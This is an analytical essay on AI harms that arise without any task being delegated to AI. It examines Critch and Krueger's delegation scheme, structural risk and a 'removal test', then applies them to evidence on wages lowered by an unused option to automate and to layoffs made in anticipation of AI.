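# AI harms that involve no delegation, and what they show about sorting AI risks by delegation

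## Delegation, structural harm and the test applied to each case

Some researchers sort AI risks by cause, asking whether a person misused a system or the system malfunctioned. Others sort by field, such as work, war or public debate. A scheme from 2020 sorts by delegation. It groups problems by whether a single person or institution delegates tasks or several do, and whether the tasks go to one AI system or several.

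Much of what people do with AI involves delegation. A company has a chatbot answer its customers, or a driver lets the car steer, and when something goes wrong, one can identify the task that was handed over. Some harms seem to involve no such hand-over. An employer may offer lower pay because software could do the job, although no software does it. A politician may dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. It is also unclear whether delegation is involved in some job losses, in the growing similarity of writing and research, in cyber conflict and in nuclear deterrence. The answer in each case depends on how delegation is defined and how one checks for it.

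### Who delegates, and to how many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced the scheme of sorting AI risks by delegation in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which asks how technical research might lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. By their definition of delegation, people who want something done "can delegate responsibility for the task to one or more AI systems".

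Each term in the definition is broad. The task can be anything. An AI system is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, which may cooperate or compete, and which an observer might equally call a tool, an agent or a society of machines. A stakeholder, the party that delegates, is either one person or an institution united enough to resemble one person from the system's perspective. Critch and Krueger leave open how united that is. They also allow the same machinery to count as one composite system for some purposes and as several for others, so neither the number of stakeholders nor the number of systems is precisely defined.

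The more familiar term in this field is alignment, which means getting an AI system to act in accordance with somebody's values. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on the 2020 report, quotes Critch and Krueger's reason for organising their work around delegation instead. Alignment is a fairly clear idea for one system and one person, but much less clear for several people who disagree. With several systems, one would have to say whether each must serve its own user well or the whole set must. Delegation is easier to extend to these cases. It also keeps the description centred on people, since Critch and Krueger wanted no argument to depend on AI systems having a point of view of their own.

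One or several on each side gives four combinations, with the humans always named first:

- Single/single delegation: one stakeholder, one system. A traveller asks a chatbot to plan a weekend away.
- Single/multi delegation: one stakeholder, several systems. A farmer has one program steer the tractor, another run the irrigation and a third watch the cattle.
- Multi/single delegation: several stakeholders, one system. Three housemates who like different temperatures share a thermostat that learns from all of them.
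- Multi/multi delegation: several stakeholders, several systems. Thousands of commuters each follow their own navigation app, and the apps between them fill a quiet side street with traffic.

A case seldom stays in the combination where it started. Critch and Krueger argue that once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rivals will have reason to build their own. They call this the multiplicity thesis. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a plunge in the stock market that they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms. Each firm had delegated to its own software, and the crash came from how the programs interacted.

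Critch and Krueger say that successful delegation needs three human capacities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, whether through code, recorded data or a keyboard. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down or dismantling it. Shutting a system down could also be called an instruction, but Critch and Krueger treat it separately because it overrides all the others. The housemates need to know why the heating comes on at five in the morning, to be able to tell the thermostat to stop, and to be able to take it off the wall.

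All three capacities describe a relation between people and a system they use, so harm without delegation would matter in practice as well as in theory. If someone suffers because of what an idle system could do, giving that system clearer instructions or a better off switch won't help.

### Handing over a task and handing over a decision

Critch and Krueger use "delegation" broadly, to mean handing responsibility for any task to an AI system. Much other writing uses it narrowly, to mean a person or an organisation handing over a decision. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, describes a gradual transfer of decision authority to software that starts and carries out actions, whereas older decision-support systems mainly made recommendations. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises a similar, long-standing view in economics, that delegating saves the attention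 of the person in charge but becomes risky when the delegate has different aims and is hard to monitor.

Whether a harm involves delegation can depend on which sense of the word we use. Suppose a firm has an AI system rank four hundred applications for one post, and a manager reads the top ten and hires one applicant. The system ranks applicants lower if they took time off to care for a child. This harm involves delegation in the broad sense, because the firm handed over the ranking, but not in the narrow sense, because the manager made the decision. A critic using the narrow sense could correctly call it an AI harm without delegation, but it would not be a counterexample to Critch and Krueger's definition, which already includes it.

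The narrow sense is also hard to apply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, but also notes that a system can influence whoever holds the right to decide, and that routine approval without real scrutiny gives little protection. *Behavioural feasible set* uses a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs exerts influence through both information and initiative. In the hiring case, the manager never saw 390 of the applications, so the ranking determined the outcome for those applicants, regardless of who had the right to decide under the firm's rules.

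An AI system can also have responsibility without authority. Research teams now assemble groups of AI systems and give each a role, such as planner or critic. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that a critic in such a group may spot a problem but have no authority to stop the work.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation more strictly, as assigning authority and responsibility along with the task, which brings in accountability for the outcome. The definition normally presumes a task more complex than a simple subroutine would handle. It excludes much of what the broad sense includes, but it doesn't quite match the narrow sense, because someone can be accountable for a task that involves no major decision.

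The broad sense of delegation has the opposite weakness, because it can cover too much. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) asks whether a person who presses the button to start an automated factory is delegating. On its account, activation triggers a system that cannot run without an outside command. Delegation typically transfers a specific function, with some expectation that the receiver accepts it. Between people, responsibility for carrying out the task passes along with the power to do so. A program cannot accept or refuse, so the human alone decides whether to transfer a function to it. If pressing "start" is enough, then every use of AI is delegation by definition, and only harms from AI that nobody uses could involve no delegation.

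For the question of harm without delegation, this is a reason to prefer the broad sense. Anyone who hands over a decision also hands over the task of making it, so a harm that involves no delegation in the broad sense involves none in the narrow sense either. But a harm can involve delegation in the broad sense and not the narrow one, as the hiring case shows. A claim that a harm involves no delegation is therefore most useful when it holds in the broad sense, and it challenges the four-way scheme only then.

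### Harm without misuse or malfunction

A year before Critch and Krueger's report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) criticised a different way of sorting risks. Most discussion at the time divided AI risks into misuse, where a person does something unethical with a system, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found this division useful but short-sighted, because it focuses on the last step before the harm, while the chain of causes often starts much further back. Technology also changes people's surroundings and incentives. It can make defensive moves hard to tell from aggressive ones, create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or make a contest look like one that only one party can win. They call looking for such effects a structural perspective. Structural harm, accordingly, is harm that arises because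 a technology changes people's incentives or surroundings, without malice or malfunction.

The illustration comes from the First World War. European armies in 1914 mobilised by rail on interlocking schedules, so governments had to decide quickly and could not easily mobilise partially or gradually to see what happened. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but on a prominent interpretation these constraints helped cause and widen a war that many scholars attribute largely to defensive decisions and uncertainty.

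Historians dispute how far the railways were to blame. A. J. P. Taylor made the strong claim that railway timetables "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen, and this claim introduces Derrick's National Archives talk, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. A century after the war, a forum of diplomatic historians, H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), still treated "war by timetable" as a contested question, along with the complicated question of how the German and Russian mobilisations drove each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge the dispute, but for their purpose the mechanism only has to be possible. It shows how a technology could do great damage while working perfectly.

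They distinguish their perspective by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse wants to stop a malicious individual, and someone who thinks in terms of accidents wants a more careful engineer. In both cases, changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the risk considerably, but from a structural perspective it often makes little difference. They suggest that asking why a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

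In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a definition. They define structural risks as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. They add that most failures in Critch and Krueger's multi/multi combination would count primarily as structural risks under this definition. So a harm can be structural and also involve a great deal of delegation. Krueger seems to see no conflict between the two ideas. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (January 2023), he wrote that the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is structural, like climate change.

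Collecting everything labelled "structural" therefore will not identify the harms that involve no delegation. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* helps narrow the search by separating AI risks that have structural causes from risks whose immediate cause need not involve AI, although AI has changed the incentives behind them.

Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in early 2018 had structural causes. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The decision to let software drive also shaped the crash, so the case involves delegation too. Harms without delegation are more likely to resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear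 example, where AI is only in the background and a crisis escalates because it might expose hidden weapons. But *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also warns against treating structural risk as a fixed category. Structure is a perspective that can be applied to any risk, and applying it does not show whether a particular harm involved delegation.

### The removal test

The removal test is a thought experiment about whether a harm would remain if everyone took back every task they have handed to AI, while the systems stayed available and people still knew what the systems could do. It is related to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about changing one agent, but it changes everyone at once, and changes only whether they delegate tasks to AI. The harm may disappear, remain in part, or remain in full.

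If people had done the firms' trading instead of algorithms, the flash crash would not have happened, at least on Critch and Krueger's account of it, because the algorithms would have had no orders to place and nothing to react to. The crash also shows that whether a harm is structural is a different question from whether delegation is essential to it. The harm was structural in Shah and colleagues' sense, since one firm's restraint might well have made little difference, but delegation was still essential to it, since restraint by all the firms would have prevented it.

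If one accepts the disputed history and lets trains stand in for AI, part of the harm in the railway example remains without delegation. If the tracks, the timetables and every general staff's knowledge of them stayed in place but no soldier boarded, the trains would carry no armies to the front. There would still be pressure to mobilise before the enemy did, because that pressure came from what the enemy's railways could do. An AI harm can likewise come partly from what systems do and partly from what people expect of them. The useful question is then how large each part is, though often nobody has measured it.

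A chess club that searches its members at tournaments shows how a harm can remain in full without delegation. Any phone can run a program far stronger than the best player alive. Shah and colleagues cite a rating of 3643 for the top programs in 2024, compared with 2882 for the highest any human had reached. The club therefore collects phones, makes players empty their pockets and treats an unusually brilliant game with suspicion. Suppose that no member has ever consulted a program during a game. Honest players still bear the searches and the suspicion. This is harm from availability, which occurs because people know or believe that AI can do something, whether or not anyone has it do so.

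A harm can also survive the test because AI had little to do with it. If frightened human traders would have produced the same crash unaided, the crash remains when the algorithms are removed, but we learn nothing about AI from it. A harm that remains without the hand-overs therefore needs a second check, which is whether it would still exist without the AI capability. It is an AI harm without delegation only if it would not. The chess club case meets this condition, because without strong programs there would be nothing to search for.

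The test has weaknesses. It requires imagining a world in which people know what AI can do although nobody has it do anything, but people usually learn this by watching others use it. A chess club that had never heard of anyone cheating might not search its players. Developers also find out what a system can do by setting it tasks, and on a strict reading of the broad sense of delegation, even those trials are hand-overs. The test should therefore leave development and testing in place, since without them there would be no capabilities to know about, and remove only the uses that come afterwards. The test also counts only hand-overs that have happened, whereas the club fears one that a player might make. Whether a merely possible hand-over should count as delegation is a conceptual question that this kind of thought experiment cannot settle.

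### People who delegated nothing

Uber's car killed a bystander who had handed nothing over to any AI system, but the death still involved delegation because Uber had handed over the driving. The result of the removal test is clear, because the crash would not have happened without that hand-over.

Economists call a cost of this sort an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the choice that caused it. In a podcast interview that *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes at length, Critch compared AI to the pollution from driving and flying, where each traveller benefits and the costs spread to everyone else. The commentary reports his belief that existential risk is more likely to come from such externalities than from a failure to align individual systems. A scheme motivated by that worry clearly has room for victims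 who never used an AI system. Its vocabulary can hide this, because Critch and Krueger count only those who delegate as stakeholders. The company is therefore the only stakeholder in the crash, although in ordinary English the pedestrian would be one too.

The removal test therefore has to cover delegation by anyone, not just by the person harmed. A worker replaced by a machine delegated nothing, but lost the job because the employer delegated the work. The case of the honest players in the chess club is different because there was no delegation for anyone to take back.

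### What a counterexample can refute

A harm passes the test if it would remain without any delegation but disappear without the AI capability. Such a harm would refute the four-way scheme only if the scheme claims to cover all AI risks.

The four combinations cover every act of delegation, because any delegation has one stakeholder or several and goes to one system or several. This does not show that they cover harms in which nobody delegates. The claim that they cover every risk from AI is separate and much stronger. Determining whether Critch and Krueger made that claim requires a close reading of their report, since they call one of its lists of risks exhaustive and another non-exhaustive.

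Some authors don't claim that their lists of AI risks are complete. Shah and colleagues say that their four risk areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and that they chose them to group harms that call for similar remedies. Finding a harm that fits none of the four areas, or fits two, therefore wouldn't refute the list. The fair complaint would be that it serves its purpose badly, for instance by leading people to overlook a large risk.

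A harm without delegation could support the same complaint against the four combinations, even if they were never presented as complete. A safety team that asked what might go wrong between the people and the systems in each combination would have no reason to think of the chess club, where the systems are switched off. How much that omission matters depends on how large such harms are in other settings.

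## Wages that fall because a firm could automate but does not

An employer may gain in a pay negotiation from an AI system it never uses, because the system would leave the employer better off if the talks failed. Economists call what a party would get without an agreement its outside option. They disagree about when an outside option changes the terms of a deal, so how common this harm can be depends partly on who is right.

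### How an unused option changes a bargain

Suppose a bookkeeper's work is worth 100 a day to a firm, and the bookkeeper could get 40 a day elsewhere. If the firm hires nobody, it gets nothing from the post. The two are therefore 60 a day better off in total if they agree, and they bargain over this surplus. If they split it equally, each gets 30 more than they would without a deal, so the wage is 70 and the firm keeps 30.

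Then an AI system comes on the market that could keep the books, though less well. After costs, it would earn the firm 20 a day. Hiring the bookkeeper still makes sense, because the two share 100 if they agree and would get a total of only 60 if they didn't. The surplus from agreeing is now 40. An equal split of that surplus gives a wage of 60 and leaves the firm with 40. The firm hires the bookkeeper and never buys the software, yet the wage has fallen by 10.

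More generally, the wage under this rule is

wage = *a* + *s* × (*y* − *a* − *v*)

where *y* is what the work is worth, *a* is the worker's outside option, *v* is the firm's, and *s* is the worker's share of the surplus. Each unit added to *v* takes *s* units off the wage. A bookkeeper who can secure 80% of the surplus would lose 16 to the same software, while one who secures only 20% would lose 4. Strong bargainers have more to lose.

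In the 1980s, the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton defended a different rule, under which an outside option matters only if it beats what the party already gets from the deal. At a wage of 70, the firm gets 30 from the bookkeeper. If the software would earn the firm only 20, the bookkeeper can ignore a threat to automate, because carrying it out would cost the firm 10, and the wage stays at 70. If the software would earn 35, the firm would automate rather than pay 70. The bookkeeper then has to concede just enough to keep the job, and the wage falls to 65.

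| What the AI system would earn the firm | Wage if the parties split the surplus | Wage if only a better option counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 70 |
| 35 | 52.5 | 65 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 65 | no hire | no hire |

If the software is worth more than 60, the firm does better using it under either rule, and the bookkeeper loses the job because the firm hands the work over. Below 60, the option to automate can lower pay even if the firm never uses it. Any such option lowers pay under the first rule, but under the second the software has to be worth more than 30, so the harm would be confined to jobs that AI could do fairly well.

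The choice between the rules depends largely on what happens during the talks. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton considered people who take turns making offers and lose something with each delay. What each side gets while bargaining then affects the split, whereas leaving for good is a separate step that a party takes only if it gains by doing so. (For the wage to start at 70 here, the bookkeeper's 40 has to come from temporary work available during the talks.) If the software takes months to install, the firm can use it only by giving up on the bookkeeper. An option worth 20 is then an empty threat, and the wage stays at 70. But if the firm can rent the software by the day, it can use it to keep the books during the dispute. The firm then loses less from delay, and the wage falls to 60 under their rule too. The objection is therefore weakest for AI systems that are cheap and quick to switch on.

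### Leduc and Liu's model of the labour market

*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), by Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, presents a model of the American economy that includes the surplus-splitting rule. Leduc and Liu wanted to explain why American unemployment and vacancies swing widely over booms and recessions while wages move little. In the standard model of job search, wages absorb much of the gain when the economy picks up, so firms have little reason to hire many more people.

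An earlier draft by Leduc and Liu (2021), *Robots or Workers?*, sets out the model in quarterly steps:

1. A firm with an unfilled vacancy draws a random cost of automating it. It gets a new draw every quarter.
2. The firm compares this cost with a threshold, which is the value of an automated post minus the value of keeping the vacancy open. If the cost is at or below the threshold, the firm buys a robot and withdraws the vacancy for good.
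3. If the cost is above the threshold, the firm advertises for a worker. Finding one takes time, and in the model's long-run state firms fill 71% of their vacancies each quarter.
4. When a firm and an applicant meet, they split the surplus equally. The firm's outside option is the value of the open vacancy, because it would keep the post open if the talks failed.

A firm that is negotiating a wage has therefore just found automation too expensive. But the value of its vacancy includes the chance that automation will cost less in the next quarter or two, and the better that chance, the less the firm needs this applicant. The standard model has no such effect, because firms can freely create vacancies until another one is worth nothing. Leduc and Liu make vacancies costly to create, so an open one still has some value if the firm doesn't hire the applicant.

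In a boom, workers become scarce, which pushes wages up. Automation also becomes more attractive, which raises the value of an open vacancy and limits how much wages rise. Hiring stays profitable for longer, so firms create more vacancies and unemployment falls further than it otherwise would.

In the data Leduc and Liu used, which run from 1985 to 2018, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment was about 37 times as volatile as real wages. Their model reproduces this figure, but they fitted it to the same data, so the match alone proves little. Comparing it with other versions of the model is more informative. When they hold automation constant, the figure drops to about 9. Halving the workers' share of the surplus then raises it only to 9.6, and doubling unemployment benefits instead raises it to 16.7. Automation therefore explains the gap in volatility much better than either alternative.

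This doesn't measure how much pay workers lose. Wages are almost equally volatile with and without the automation mechanism, with standard deviations of 0.029 and 0.030, and nearly all of the difference is in vacancies and unemployment. Volatility also shows little about the average level of wages. The size of the effect has changed between drafts. In the 2021 version, holding automation constant removes about three quarters of the relative volatility. A third-party summary of the February 2023 revision, also titled *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, gives a reduction of only 36%.

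The model doesn't separate the threat of automation from its use, either. Robots produce about 32% of output in its long-run state. The probability that a firm will automate is also the measure of the threat, so there would be no threat if no firm were ever going to automate. When Leduc and Liu hold automation constant, they hold both the threat and the use constant.

The option to automate also has some benefit for workers in the model, because a vacancy is worth more to a firm that could automate it later, so firms create more vacancies. In the main version, an improvement in automation technology lowers both wages and unemployment. The fall in unemployment depends on how slow and costly hiring is. When Leduc and Liu make vacancies cheaper to post and jobs shorter-lived, the same improvement raises unemployment. In *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), a short article for general readers,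 Leduc and Liu also linked the threat of automation to stagnant wages and to workers' falling share of national income.

### American occupations

A direct test would compare the pay of workers whose employers could automate but have not. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, studied occupations instead. Arnoud combined wages from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, with an index of how easily machines could take over each occupation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had compiled the index for their estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

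Arnoud found that the threat of automation lowers wages, and lowers them more where unions are stronger. The surplus-splitting rule predicts this difference, since workers who get a larger share of the surplus lose more when it shrinks. Arnoud also found that experience in an occupation raises pay less when the occupation is under threat. Leduc and Liu, describing a 2018 draft that used the survey for 2013, report that after controlling for workers' observable characteristics, Arnoud found lower wage growth in more automatable occupations.

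The index separates the threat of automation from its adoption by rating what machines could do, not what employers have bought. But some employers have probably begun to use machines in the occupations that machines could take over. Those employers need fewer people, the people they let go compete for the remaining jobs, and wages fall even in firms that have automated nothing. Arnoud's method would count this fall as an effect of the threat, although actual automation elsewhere caused it. Wages in automatable occupations may also be falling for other reasons, such as competition from abroad. The index itself is open to dispute because it relies on subjective judgements about which occupations machines could take over completely.

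Arnoud had planned a test that could have addressed some of this. Equitable Growth's 2018 grant description, *Automation threat and wage bargaining*, outlines a study of British data that match employees with their employers. If such data also record which firms have automated, a researcher can restrict the analysis to those that have not.

### German factories

*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) studies German manufacturing from the late 1990s to 2018. It measures the markdown, which is the extra revenue a firm would get from one more worker, divided by the wage. The markdown suits this question because a weaker bargaining position should lower workers' pay without changing what their work is worth. In the bookkeeper's case, the ratio of the work's value to the wage rises from 1.43 to 1.67 when the software comes on the market. Byambasuren puts the average markdown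 in German manufacturing at 1.27, so workers receive about 79 cents of each extra euro they bring in.

Byambasuren measures the threat of automation by district, not by firm. A district counts as more exposed when the German car industry adds more robots and employs a larger share of local people. Local conditions might affect how many robots German firms buy, so Byambasuren predicts each district's exposure from robots installed in six other European countries. A better or cheaper robot should appeal to carmakers everywhere, but the bargaining position of workers in one German district is unlikely to affect what a French carmaker buys.

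Across all districts and workers, one more robot per thousand workers changes the markdown by an estimated 0.0001, which is close to zero, with a standard error of 0.0035. Byambasuren also found no clear effect on the wages of routine workers, whose tasks robots can most easily take over. The main result is for a much smaller group. Exposure to robots increases employers' power over routine workers in East German districts with low union coverage.

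This result calls for caution. For East German routine workers as a whole, the effect is significant at the 1% level by the usual calculation, but not once Byambasuren allows for districts with similar industries tending to share the same shocks. The foreign figures are also a weaker guide to German exposure in the low-union districts. An effect that appears only after dividing the workforce by region, type of task and union coverage is also more likely to be a fluke than one that holds across the whole workforce.

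The evidence only partly separates the threat of automation from actual adoption. Only about 7% of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, so a district can be heavily exposed while most of its employers have no robots. But the measure of exposure is based on robots that German carmakers did install. Byambasuren accepts that the effects of threat and adoption are hard to separate within firms that have adopted robots, since their remaining workers may face a threat of further automation. District markdowns also give more weight to plants with higher sales, so a few large plants with robots could drive the result. Byambasuren suggests that car plants in the East may have few robots because most of the major manufacturers are in the West. If so, the eastern result would be closer to the effect of threat alone, but this is conjecture.

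Cause and effect could also run the other way. *Monopsony and Automation* (2023), a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, argues that employers with power over wages have stronger incentives to automate, because they have to raise pay for everyone to attract one more worker, so that worker costs them more than the wage. The foreign robot figures help with this problem, but only if robots abroad affect German pay solely through robots in Germany. The method fails if automated French factories take business from German ones.

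Arnoud and Byambasuren also disagree about unions. Arnoud found a larger effect where unions are strong, and Byambasuren found one only where they are weak. Both could be right. American union members may have had more to lose, while German unions mostly bargain for an entire industry in a region, so one factory's ability to automate may have little effect on the talks. Or at least one of the results may reflect something other than bargaining.

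A technology that nobody has adopted yet can even raise pay. Byambasuren cites Cavounidis and colleagues (2023), who studied American teamsters, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons, in the early 1900s, when motor trucks were coming. Young people avoided an occupation that looked likely to disappear, and those who entered it earned more as compensation for the risk. Bargaining theory does not account for this if it assumes that the same people will take the job whatever they expect of its future.

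The evidence from Germany and America is about robots and older computer technology, so it doesn't show how the threat of being replaced by a chatbot affects pay. Byambasuren's data and the data in Leduc and Liu's 2021 draft end in 2018, before language models were in common use at work. An employer can start using a language model far more quickly than an industrial robot, which should make a threat to automate more credible. That speed also makes the threat easier to carry out, so fewer firms may leave the option unused for long.

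### Applying the removal test to pay

The bookkeeper's firm has delegated nothing to an AI system. The software does not keep its accounts, screen applicants or recommend a wage. If everyone took back every task they had given to AI but the software stayed on sale, the firm would still have an option worth 20 and the wage would still be 60. If the software did not exist, the wage would be 70. The whole loss of 10 therefore comes from the software's capability rather than from delegation, which makes this the clearest candidate for an AI harm without delegation. This is true even if delegation is defined broadly to include handing over any task, not just decisions. The firm may have learned from a trial that the software would earn it 20, but this test leaves trials in place.

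The wage can fall even if the software is no good. If the bookkeeper wrongly believes that the software would earn the firm 20, and the firm doesn't correct the mistake, the bookkeeper may well settle for 60. The wage then recovers only if we imagine away the belief as well as the capability.

The bookkeeper is harmed even though the firm gains exactly the 10 that the bookkeeper loses, because we don't normally require a net loss before we say that someone has been harmed. A worker who loses a job to a cheaper machine is worse off even if customers gain more than the worker loses. The searches at the chess club are different, since the players lose time and dignity that nobody else gains. Total output is the same at either wage, so the bookkeeper's loss would not show up in output figures, and one would have to look at how people divide the output.

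Actual pay cuts probably come partly from delegation and partly from the unused option to automate. Suppose other firms in town have handed their bookkeeping to software, so that the bookkeeper could now get only 30 elsewhere. The surplus is then 50 and the wage 55, which is 15 less than before AI. If those firms all took their bookkeeping back, the bookkeeper could get 40 elsewhere and the wage would rise to 60. So only 5 of the 15 lost depended on delegation, and that delegation was by other employers. None of the three studies divides a real wage loss in this way. The example shows that an unused option can harm people by itself, but how much of any actual fall in pay it causes is still unknown.

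The result also depends on undoing the hand-overs while still allowing them. If the firm made a binding promise never to replace the bookkeeper with software, its option to automate would be worth nothing and the wage would return to 70. The wage is lower because the firm could still delegate the work, which leaves open whether possible delegation should count as delegation. The promise would cost the firm 10 a day, even though it was not going to use the software.

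## Job losses before and after work is handed to AI

The bookkeeper whose firm could automate kept the job at lower pay. People can also lose a job, or never get one, before any AI system has taken over the work. Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks to process claims. It might dismiss 30 because software now processes many of the claims. Or it might dismiss 30 because it expects to have such software next year, and leave the other 70 to manage until then. People call both displacement by AI, and the clerks are out of work either way, but in the second case the insurer has not yet handed over any claims.

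Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a company cut jobs before or after handing the work to AI. Early in 2026 the payments company Block cut more than 4,000 jobs, about 40% of its workforce, according to Fortune (2026). *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. AI systems may already have been doing the work, or Dorsey may have expected them to do it soon.

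### Cuts made in expectation of AI

*Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) presents a survey that tries to separate job cuts made in anticipation of AI from those made after AI was put to work. The survey covered 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*. Work Forward's newsletter article *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that, in anticipation of AI, 39% of the executives' organisations had made low to moderate cuts in headcount, 21% had made large cuts, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to work.

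Many more firms seem to have cut jobs in anticipation of AI than because of its actual use, but the gap is smaller than a later report on the survey suggests. The report, as quoted in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, puts anticipatory cuts at thirty times the number from actual use. This appears to divide 60% by 2%, but the 60% includes low to moderate cuts, while the 2% includes only large ones. Comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten to one. The report also describes the anticipatory cuts as "actual or planned", so some may not have happened yet. It comes from the Return on AI Institute, which Davenport and Srinivasan co-founded. The institute's sponsor, Scaled Agile, promotes its own model for adopting AI, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet*, and so stands to benefit from the message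 that firms are managing AI badly.

Percentages of firms also don't show how many jobs were lost. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a count. It reports a survey of American financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, with nearly 750 responses collected between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives estimated how much the use of AI had changed employment at their firms in 2025 and how much it would do so in 2026. Their answers imply essentially no effect on total employment in 2025.

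In a revised version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues estimate an expected loss of about 502,000 American jobs in 2026 (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of the workforce. Half of the executives surveyed wrote that AI would replace no roles at their firm, 44% described some replacement and 6% were unsure. Fortune reported that the numbers would mean a ninefold increase in AI-related layoffs, but firms can also reduce headcount by leaving vacancies unfilled.

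The survey also provides a partial test of whether firms cut jobs before adopting AI, because it includes firms that had not invested in it. One in five of these firms expected AI to replace some roles, but as a group they reported no systematic fall in employment. On average, they attributed a 0.09% rise in employment to AI in 2025 and expected another 0.06% in 2026. If firms without AI were widely cutting jobs to prepare for it, these figures should reflect some of those cuts.

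Several explanations could reconcile this with Davenport and Srinivasan's results. Early cuts may be concentrated in firms that already use some AI and expect more from it. That would describe most of their sample, since 90% reported getting value from AI. Firm size may also matter. Half of the firms in the American survey had no more than about 118 employees, and its smaller firms expected AI to increase their headcount slightly, while its larger ones expected cuts. The wording may matter too. Baslandze and colleagues asked about the effects of using AI, so an executive who had frozen hiring to prepare for it could reasonably have answered that nothing had changed.

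Executives may also misjudge how soon AI will let them manage with fewer people. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to the company's 2025 survey expected AI to reduce headcount over the following year, but only 14% reported a reduction when the year was over. In 2026 the share expecting cuts rose to 39%. These figures don't measure early cuts, since a firm that expects to need fewer people next year may wait, but they suggest that firms that act on such expectations will often act too soon.

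### AI as a pretext

Some observers doubt that AI caused the cuts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses the term "AI washing" for blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway, although he also thinks some displacement is real, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. Work Forward quotes Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times*, who observed that blaming AI sounds better than citing a need to protect profit margins and is politically safer than blaming tariffs. Large technology companies have another reason to blame AI, because a smaller workforce helps to advertise the AI they sell.

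*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a survey of managers about how the availability of AI will affect their hiring. Among 129 firms whose revenue had been falling and was expected to keep falling, 41.9% expected to hire fewer entry-level employees because of AI, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily falling nor steadily growing. Firms with falling revenue would probably be hiring less anyway, so some of these managers may be blaming AI for a drop in hiring caused by weak sales. But a firm that is short of money also has more reason to look for savings, and may really plan to use AI to make them. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

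Other surveys find few job losses from AI. ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains* reports that about 90% of 6,000 executives surveyed in America, Britain, Germany and Australia saw no effect on employment over the past three years. Gallup found that only 1% of laid-off American workers named AI as the primary reason. But people who have lost their jobs may not know why, and a survey of laid-off workers leaves out anyone who never got hired. Tom's Hardware also cites a European Central Bank analysis that found no significant overall difference in job creation or destruction between firms that use AI and firms that don't. This is evidence against large losses from actual use, but weaker evidence against cuts made before a firm uses AI, because firms that don't use AI may be making those cuts too.

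A pretext can also be part of the cause. Suppose managers want to cut 500 jobs to protect profits, but they tell the board that the cuts will prepare the company for AI. If the board approves the cuts only for that reason, its belief about AI helped cause the job losses.

### Why a firm might shrink early

Cutting jobs before the software works is sometimes a mistake. In a Careerminds survey that HCAMag cites, nearly a third of employers had rehired for between 25% and 50% of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. But a firm can have a sound reason to shrink early if dismissing people is expensive.

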